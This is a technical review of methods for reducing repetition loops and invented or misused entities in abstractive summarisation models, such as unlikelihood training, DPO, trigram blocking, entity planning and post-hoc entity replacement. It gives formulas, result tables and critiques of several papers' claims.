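Unlikelihood training, DITTO and repetition dropout are training methods that reduced repetition in language models without constraining the decoder. Nair and Singh applied unlikelihood training to summarization. On CNN/DailyMail, it cut the share of repeated 4-grams in their small Transformer's summaries from 24.2% to 9.4% and raised ROUGE-1 from 21.3 to 25.4. Evaluators compared 50 pairs of summaries and found those from the model trained this way less repetitive in 90% of cases and better at capturing the article's essence in 74%.

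The human evaluation did not cover faithfulness, and in one printed example the model trained against repetition made a factual error. The article says that a man received a two-year suspended sentence for killing his sick wife. The ordinary model repeated "the middle of the middle of", while the model trained against repetition wrote that he had received "a three-month suspended jail term". A reader would recognise the repetition as a malfunction but might believe the false jail term. Both models scored far below the ROUGE-1 achieved by copying the first three sentences, so the example is little evidence of how often BART would replace repetition with a factual error.

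More recent work uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. Here the rejected output is a loop. For a source $x$, a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a fixed copy from before this stage, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, making the loop about 22,000 times less probable lowers the loss to 0.31, even if the preferred output becomes no more likely. The model can therefore learn to avoid the loop without learning what to write instead.

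*DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to models that transcribe scanned pages. DPO reduced the models' rate of loops by up to 87.6%, and transcription quality stayed the same or improved. The two released models looped on 0.40% and 0.20% of pages. This is encouraging for summarisation, because transcription also works from a source and a false word lowers its quality score. But the page determines nearly every word of a transcription, so the model has little room to invent plausible content.

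Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, used DPO to train against three kinds of loops in a system that explains financial software code. The rejected outputs in their training data repeated a passage 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. DPO worked against all three kinds, whereas a presence penalty of 1.2 stopped only one. They overstate the case when they call DPO a model-level cure and say that decoding methods treat symptoms. DPO changes the model, but it still penalises the loop itself, and it does not supply missing information if that is why the model loops.

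For summaries, the choice of preferred output would matter a great deal, because using XSum's references would reward the unsupported details that many of them contain. A safer choice might be the model's own summary, checked for errors and cut off just before the repetition begins, so that the model learns to stop there.

### Ending the summary instead

A model sometimes repeats itself when its summary should have ended. Blocking the repeat then hides the problem and forces the decoder to generate new content. Suppose a summary that began "The court met" has covered everything important. The end marker has a probability of 0.3 and "The" has 0.5, so greedy decoding writes "The", followed by "court" with probability 0.9. Trigram blocking takes effect only at the next word, where it rules out "met". The most likely remaining word is "adjourned", with probability 0.03, although the article mentions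 no adjournment.

By this point the decoder is in the middle of a sentence and very unlikely to produce the end marker. Yet the path to "The court adjourned" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.03, or 0.014, far below the 0.3 for ending earlier. Beam search would keep the finished summary as a candidate and usually choose it, unless a length penalty strongly favoured the longer one.

In an extreme case, Paulus and colleagues trained a model with ROUGE as its only reward, and its summary of a report on a Formula One race ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and finally "And." This summary still had the highest ROUGE-1 of the three they printed for that article. Human judges rated the model's readability 4.18 out of 10, against 6.76 for ordinary training. Paulus and colleagues blame the reward. Trigram blocking cannot be the only cause, since their other models also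 used it without ending this way. But blocking may have contributed, because a model that is rewarded for continuing and cannot repeat itself may have little left to write except fragments.

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence for stopping the search sooner. None of their runs looped when beam search stopped as soon as it had found five complete outputs, but 60% looped when it continued past that point. Stopping sooner can help only if complete outputs already exist, so the model had apparently finished several times before the search went on into a loop. The experiment did not involve summaries, but summarisers have the same setting, and it changes no words within a sentence.

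A maximum length is a much cruder tool. It limits how long a loop can run but does not prevent one, since 120 tokens leave room for "The court met ." thirty times. In *Get To The Point*, the search almost never reached its 120-token limit, so most of the repetition must have come from summaries that repeated a sentence or two and then ended normally. A minimum length can do harm, because it blocks the end marker when the model may have run out of supported content.

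### The fixes compared

The figures below come from different models and tasks, so they do not rank the methods.

| Fix | Where it acts | What it forbids or discourages | Measured effect on repetition | Known effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Cross-attention, through training | Returning to source words already used | Repeated trigrams from 32.6% to 13.0% in a convolutional summariser | Not measured separately |
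| Trigram blocking | Decoding | Any token that completes an earlier trigram | From 32.6% to 0% in the same summariser | Combined quality score rose on a repetitive model and fell on a better one |
| Regenerating repeated sentences | Decoding | A sentence that closely matches an earlier one | From 32.6% to 0.4% in the same summariser | Combined quality score rose on both models |
| Repetition penalty | Decoding | Every token already used | Up to about 4% of reasoning answers still looped | Not measured on summaries |
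| LZ penalty | Decoding | Tokens that make the text easier to compress | Almost no loops in two reasoning models | Not measured on summaries, though answers stayed accurate |
| Unlikelihood training | Training | Tokens already used | Repeated 4-grams from 24.2% to 9.4% in a small summariser | Not measured |
| DPO | Training | Whole outputs that loop | Up to 87.6% fewer loops in transcription | Not measured on summaries, though transcription quality held |
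| Early stopping | Beam search | Searching on after enough complete outputs | Loops from 60% to 0% of runs in code explanation | Not measured |

A decoding fix can be limited to the summaries that need it. Cardoso and colleagues mention systems that detect a loop during generation and rerun the request with another model or decoding method. A summariser could similarly generate without blocking and, if a loop appears, either try again with blocking or cut the text at the last complete sentence before the loop. A second attempt takes extra computation, but it would rarely be necessary for a model like PEGASUS, which seldom repeats itself according to its developers. The added computation would therefore be small, and a legitimate second mention of a date or name would usually survive.

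## Whether invented entities can be prevented or corrected

A program can detect repetition from the summary alone, but it also needs the source to detect an invented entity. It can check the source before the model generates the summary, during decoding, or after the summary is finished. Developers can also train a model to invent less by cleaning the reference summaries it learns from or by penalising invented words. Researchers tested most of these methods on XSum, where the reference summaries contain many unsupported details.

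### Planning the entities first

Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, trained PEGASUS to list a summary's entities before writing it. They extracted the names, dates and numbers from each reference summary and placed them in front of it, in order. The decoder learns to write the list and then the summary, so a program can step in between:

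1. The decoder writes a plan, such as "Grace Okafor | Leeds | Thursday".
2. The program strikes out every entity, or part of one, that the article does not contain. This leaves "Okafor | Leeds".
3. The decoder continues from the shortened plan and might write "Judge Okafor heard the mill workers' appeal in Leeds".

Planning by itself made the entities in the summaries match those in the references more often on both CNN/DailyMail and XSum. ROUGE-1 rose from 44.05 to 45.11 on CNN/DailyMail and from 47.56 to 47.80 on XSum. Planning did not make the entities more faithful, because a model trained on unfaithful references also learns to plan unsupported entities.

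Narayan and colleagues tested striking out only on XSum. About 7,800 of its test articles lack at least one entity that their reference mentions. The table gives results for these articles, including average faithfulness scores from human judges. The judges rated 50 summaries per system from 1 to 5. "Filtered" models were trained only on the 62,700 references whose entities all appear in the article.

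| System | Entity precision | Judges' score | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS without a plan | 36.1% | 3.15 | 48.9 |
| With a plan | 35.7% | 3.31 | 49.0 |
| With a plan, striking out | 74.6% | 3.53 | 44.9 |
| With a plan, filtered | 49.1% | 3.55 | 44.3 |
| With a plan, filtered, striking out | 82.6% | 3.85 | 42.9 |

In the model trained on all the data, striking out entities doubled entity precision but raised the judges' score by only 0.2. The last system was significantly better than plain PEGASUS, but neither of the two increases from striking out was significant on its own. ROUGE had to fall here, because these references contain the entities that the program removes.

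On the other 3,500 test articles, which contain every entity in their reference summaries, striking out entities raised precision from 75% to 94% in the model trained on all the data. The judges' score fell from 4.13 to 4.09, so Narayan and colleagues are not quite right that the judges' scores improved across the board, though none of the differences on these articles was significant.

One football story helps explain why the judges saw so little improvement. The model planned "Walsall | Falkirk | Liam Leahy | two" and wrote that Walsall had signed Leahy on a two-year deal. After the program removed "Liam" and "two" from the plan, the model wrote that he had joined "on a free transfer". The version trained on filtered data wrote "for an undisclosed fee". At least one of these phrases must be wrong, and neither contains an entity for the program to check. The reference confirms the two-year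 contract, so the decoder replaced a true detail with a doubtful one.

### Rejecting unsupported words during the search

King, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Say What You Don't Know*, changed BART's beam search so that it rejects words the article does not seem to support. Their method, Pinocchio, applies up to eight checks to the most probable next tokens, and a token needs to pass only one. The checks are of these kinds:

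- The model is confident, meaning that the entropy of its prediction is low (below 1.0 on XSum).
- The parts of the article that the decoder attends to most contain the token or a similar word.
- The token is a common word, or a separate language model also ranks it among its top five guesses.

If every candidate fails, the search deletes the last token of each partial summary and tries a different continuation. If it has to backtrack too often and remains uncertain, it stops without producing a summary.

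Since a word needs to pass only one check, an invented word generated with high confidence is accepted on that basis alone. A word can also pass the separate language model's check just because it is the usual word in that kind of sentence, which may also be why the decoder invented it.

Models often have no likely way to complete a summary without inventing an entity. In a sample of 43 XSum references about football signings, every one gave the player's full name and 88% gave his position, so BART assigns little probability to a summary that omits them. When an article gives only "Mr" and a surname, BART always generates a first name. King and colleagues had to add a rule that replaces an unsupported first name with "Mr" or "Ms", which requires guessing the person's gender.

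How often the search fails depends heavily on the dataset. In the third dataset below, the task is to describe scientific concepts based on research papers.

| Dataset | Test examples | Summaries produced | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 10,990 | 10,943 | 0.4% |
| XSum | 11,333 | 8,345 | 26% |
| Scientific concepts | 5,839 | 2,335 | 60% |

Annotators judged 28.7% of BART's XSum summaries fully supported, compared with 42.2% of Pinocchio's. Most of the benefit came from producing no summary for some articles, as Pinocchio produced 211 summaries in this test and BART 282. The number of fully supported summaries rose only from about 81 to 89, while the number with some fault fell from about 201 to 122. Rewriting helped more on scientific concepts, where the number of fully supported descriptions rose from about 56 to 82. Fluency fell slightly on both datasets.

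Declining to summarise is still useful where the software can show the article's opening instead. But a developer would have to tune the method for each summariser, because in preliminary tests the settings that worked for BART did not work for PEGASUS.

*Constrained Abstractive Summarization* (2020) describes an earlier method that guides the search with words taken from the source. In some of its printed examples, the constraints made faithful summaries unfaithful. A source word can easily end up in the wrong role. The method generally did better when a person chose the constraints.

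### Replacing entities afterwards

A finished summary is easier to check because all its entities are visible at once. Chen and colleagues, whose method corrected the date of Ban Ki-moon's re-election, look for entities in the summary that do not appear in the article. They replace each one with article entities of the same type, such as one date with another, to create candidate summaries. A classifier built on BART then scores the candidates and the original summary, and they keep the one with the highest score.

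To train the classifier, they took XSum references whose entities all occur in the article and made false versions by swapping in other entities from the same article. Part of the loss is

$$\max(0,\ \hat y_- - \hat y_+ + \gamma)$$

where $\hat y_+$ is the score of the true version and $\hat y_-$ that of the false one. It is zero only when the true version wins by at least the margin $\gamma$. With a margin of 0.2, scores of 0.7 and 0.6 give a loss of 0.1.

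Suppose a summary says that Judge Okafor heard the appeal on Thursday, but the article puts the hearing on Tuesday and mentions a ruling due on Friday. If the classifier picks "Friday" over "Tuesday" as the correction, it turns an extrinsic error into an intrinsic one, because the day now comes from the article but belongs to a different event. Either choice raises entity precision to 1.

This happened often. The method changed 13.3% of BART's XSum summaries, and two expert annotators judged 95 of the changed ones before and after:

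| Judgement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| Extrinsic error | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Intrinsic error | 1.7% | 29.1% |

Across all XSum summaries, the net gain is about five faithful summaries per hundred. Many of the new errors probably arose where the article had no correct replacement, as with Helmut Kohl's age. Training could not prepare the classifier for those cases, because its training examples always included a correct version. The method also replaced a correct inference by another summariser with an error, changing "three fugitives" to "two" because the article never used the word "three", although three people were involved.

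A system can also generate many summaries and choose the one least likely to contain invented entities, rather than edit a single summary. In *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023) used BART to generate 77 summaries of each article with various decoding settings. They calculated the share of each summary's entities that were missing from the article (one minus entity precision), kept the summaries with the lowest share, and picked the most probable of those.

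On XSum, this method cut the proportion of summaries with any outside entity from 52.5% to 21.5%. On CNN/DailyMail, the proportion fell from 3.9% to almost zero. The method always picks a summary without outside entities if there is one, so for roughly a fifth of the XSum articles, all 77 attempts must have contained an outside entity.

On XSum, ROUGE-1 fell from 45.3 with ordinary beam search to 40.2 with the entity criterion, which Akani and colleagues describe as a significant drop. Almost all of the loss came from how they generated and ranked the candidates, since picking the most probable of the 77 summaries without considering entities already gave 40.3. A better set of candidates might keep most of the benefit with little loss in ROUGE-1.

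It is less certain whether readers would notice the benefit. Two annotators checked the entities in summaries of only ten XSum articles. After discussion, they judged that 62% of the entities were used correctly, compared with 49% for beam search, but one of them had seen no difference before the discussion.

Newer systems let a language model rewrite doubtful passages. *AgenticSum* (2026), which summarises clinical text, flags spans that fail an entailment check or that the model generated with little attention to the source. It rewrites only those spans, then checks the summary again. Unlike swapping entities, rewriting can delete a detail that has no correct replacement.

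### Training against misused entities

Checks against the article miss entities that the summary takes from it and misuses. Shen, Liang and Xuan (2023), in *Mitigating Intrinsic Named Entity-Related Hallucinations of Abstractive Text Summarization*, tried to prevent these errors in training. They fine-tuned the smaller version of BART with two extra losses. One teaches the encoder to match an entity with the sentences that concern it, and the other with the pronouns that refer to it. Both have the form

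$$\max(0,\ s_- - s_+ + \lambda m)$$

where $s_+$ is the score of a correct pair, $s_-$ that of a wrong pair, and $m$ a base margin. The factor $\lambda$ runs from 1 to 3 and grows when the model has trouble locating the entity in the text. With scores of 0.7 and 0.5 and a base margin of 0.2, the loss is zero for an easy entity with $\lambda$ at 1, and 0.2 for a harder one with $\lambda$ at 2.

Shen and colleagues then counted errors in 100 summaries from each dataset:

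| Errors per 100 summaries | CNN/DailyMail, before | CNN/DailyMail, after | XSum, before | XSum, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names from the article, misused | 17 | 7 | 23 | 12 |
| Names from outside the article | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Other errors | 11 | 17 | 56 | 42 |
| Total | 36 | 31 | 80 | 55 |

The training clearly reduced the errors it targeted, but on CNN/DailyMail an increase in other mistakes, such as wrong numbers and misspellings, offset more than half of that gain. Using only the loss that matches entities with sentences gave a lower error total on CNN/DailyMail, 24, but a higher one on XSum, 71. The rate of one name from outside the source per 100 XSum summaries looks far too low compared with other studies. Shen and colleagues count wrong numbers, places and events separately, which may explain part of the gap.

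### Span-level fine-tuning

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, penalise the exact words that a model got wrong. They object to training on artificial errors because these often differ from the mistakes models make. Instead, they had four open language models summarise articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSum and dialogues from SamSum. They then gave GPT-4o two worked examples and asked it to explain its reasoning before listing every span inconsistent with the source. They counted a summary with no listed spans as faithful.

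The result was a training set of 111,897 summaries. The share with at least one unfaithful span was:

| Model | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | SamSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64% | 70% | 83% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 55% | 56% | 52% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22% | 39% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 25% | 30% |

These rates cover all unfaithful content, not only entities. The models followed an instruction and were not fine-tuned on the datasets' reference summaries. That may partly explain why Llama 3.1 8B was unfaithful on only a quarter of XSum articles, whereas Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in about three quarters of the summaries from systems trained on XSum. But Llama also differs greatly from those systems, and GPT-4o may be more lenient than human annotators.

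Huang and colleagues compared three ways to use the labels. Each gives faithful examples a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ and unfaithful ones a weight of $\varepsilon$. If $H$ is the set of unfaithful tokens in a summary, the first two methods use these losses on it:

$$L_{\text{ascent}}=\varepsilon\sum_{t\in H}\log p_t\qquad\qquad L_{\text{unlikelihood}}=-\varepsilon\sum_{t\in H}\log(1-p_t)$$

The unlikelihood and gradient-ascent losses both fall as the model gives the unfaithful tokens less probability, but only the gradient-ascent loss can fall without limit. For a token whose probability is already down to 0.01, the unlikelihood loss is about $0.01\varepsilon$ and can fall no further than zero. The gradient-ascent loss is $-4.6\varepsilon$ and drops by another $2.3\varepsilon$ with every further tenfold reduction in probability. This probably explains why gradient ascent helped only with $\varepsilon$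 at 0.01 and could destroy a model's ability to write coherently at higher weights, while unlikelihood training still worked at 0.7.

The third method, task vector negation, trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones, then combines their parameters:

$$\theta=\theta_0+(1-\varepsilon)(\theta_+-\theta_0)-\varepsilon(\theta_--\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original model. Huang and colleagues describe the second copy as learning from whole unfaithful summaries, so this method may not use the span labels.

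The baseline in the next table is a model fine-tuned only on the faithful summaries. The scores are from G-Eval, which uses GPT-4o to rate consistency with the source, and higher scores are better.

| Model and dataset | Baseline | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, CNN/DailyMail | 4.14 | 4.17 | 4.31 | 4.08 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, XSum | 3.88 | 3.84 | 4.10 | 3.74 |
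| Llama 3.1 8B, CNN/DailyMail | 4.73 | 4.74 | 4.80 | 4.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, XSum | 4.59 | 4.63 | 4.70 | 4.69 |

Unlikelihood training improved every model on every dataset. Task vector negation worked well with the larger models but made Llama 3.2 1B worse on all three datasets, so the claim that every method helps regardless of the model is overstated.

GPT-4o both labelled the training data and graded the results, so a model could score higher by learning quirks in GPT-4o's labelling rather than by becoming more faithful. The improvement is more likely to be real because AlignScore, which does not depend on GPT-4o, also rose with unlikelihood training, for example from 0.906 to 0.919 for Llama 3.1 8B on XSum. The paper acknowledges that nobody checked the span labels against human judgement, and it does not report how many summaries remained unfaithful after training.

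Two studies from 2026 use preference training instead. One of them, *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), used direct preference optimisation to train models to prefer a correct summary over a corrupted copy of it. This raised a faithfulness score for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters from 0.72 to 0.77, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.73. At 3 and 7 billion parameters, preference training did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

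When Lakara and colleagues corrupted summaries only by replacing entities with false ones, the small model scored 0.71, below ordinary fine-tuning. It reached 0.77 only when they also rewrote a little of the summary to add unsupported information. Learning to reject false entities evidently did not teach the model to be faithful in general.

In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on summaries by clinicians nearly doubled its hallucinations, to 57 in the test set, even though the text became more fluent. Imitating expert references can therefore increase hallucination on datasets other than XSum and in models newer than BART. Preference training guided by a hallucination detector reduced the number to 15, about half of what the model produced with no fine-tuning.

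### Right names, wrong claims

A summary can be unfaithful even when its entities are right, contrary to the assumption behind most of these methods. In an example from Shen and colleagues, an article reports that the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights counted 310,000 deaths in the civil war and that the UN estimated at least 220,000. The summary attributes the 310,000 figure to the UN. Entity precision is still perfect, because both the organisation and the number appear in the article.

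In another case, from Huang and colleagues, Robert offers to collect balloons for Pam and asks her to text him the shop's address. The summary has Robert "providing the address of the store". It gets the people, errand and shop right but reverses who needed the address. A plan, a swap or an entity count would not correct this error. Span labels can identify it, and after unlikelihood training the model correctly wrote that Robert had requested the address.

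In BART's CNN/DailyMail summaries, Akani and colleagues inspected 145 entities that exactly matched the source article and found that 10% were used incorrectly. If each summary had five such entities and the errors were independent, about 41% of summaries would contain at least one misused entity.

Even a perfect filter for unsupported names, numbers and dates would also miss most of the CNN/DailyMail errors counted above. Before the new training, Shen and colleagues found 36 errors in 100 summaries, of which 8 were names from outside the article and 6 were wrong numbers or times. The filter would have left at least 22 errors. It would help more on XSum, because more of the errors there involve details that the article lacks.

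### Comparing summaries at equal levels of copying

Checks against the article's wording encourage copying, which by itself makes summaries more faithful. Ladhak and colleagues trained four BART models at different levels of copying, and a line through their results gives the faithfulness expected at each level. To show that it does more than copy, a method has to produce summaries that are more faithful than this line predicts for the same level of copying.

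Besides Gigaword, they ran this test on WikiHow, a collection of instructions with one-sentence summaries. They also built a selector that takes the four models' outputs, keeps those that a classifier labels faithful, and picks the one that copies least. The last column gives values interpolated between the four models. For WikiHow, the interpolation is based on the assumption that the copying and faithfulness columns are swapped in one of the paper's tables, as the other tables imply.

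| Method | Words found in the source | Judged faithful | Expected at that level of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss truncation, WikiHow | 84.9% | 87.8% | 88.7% |
| Goyal and Durrett, WikiHow | 84.2% | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Selector, WikiHow | 78.7% | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| Selector, Gigaword | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

The selector scored above the line on both datasets, so a summariser can become more faithful without copying more. The margins are small, however. The paper gives the ordinary model's faithfulness on WikiHow as 88.3% in one comparison and 86.9% in another, so a one-point difference on that dataset means little. Training the selector's classifier also requires human judgements.

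Perfect selection would achieve much more. When Ladhak and colleagues used the human judgements to choose among the four Gigaword outputs, 98% of the chosen summaries were faithful, and only 64% of their words came from the source. BART could usually generate a faithful summary partly in new words, but it was hard to identify which output was faithful.

None of the entity methods in this section has gone through this test, but a rough estimate is possible for Chen and colleagues' replacements. Changing one word in a 23-word summary raises copying by about four points. Even on the steepest part of the Gigaword line, that much extra copying raises faithfulness by only about three points, whereas the replacements raised it by 36 points among the summaries they changed. XSum's line may be steeper, but it would have to be about twelve times as steep to account for the gain. Putting the right word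 in the right place evidently improved faithfulness more than extra copying alone would have.

It is unclear whether span-level fine-tuning prevents invented entities. Llama 3.1 8B gained about 0.1 on a five-point scale on XSum, but slightly more copying from the source could produce a gain of that size. Huang and colleagues could test this by counting how many words in each model's existing summaries come from the source.
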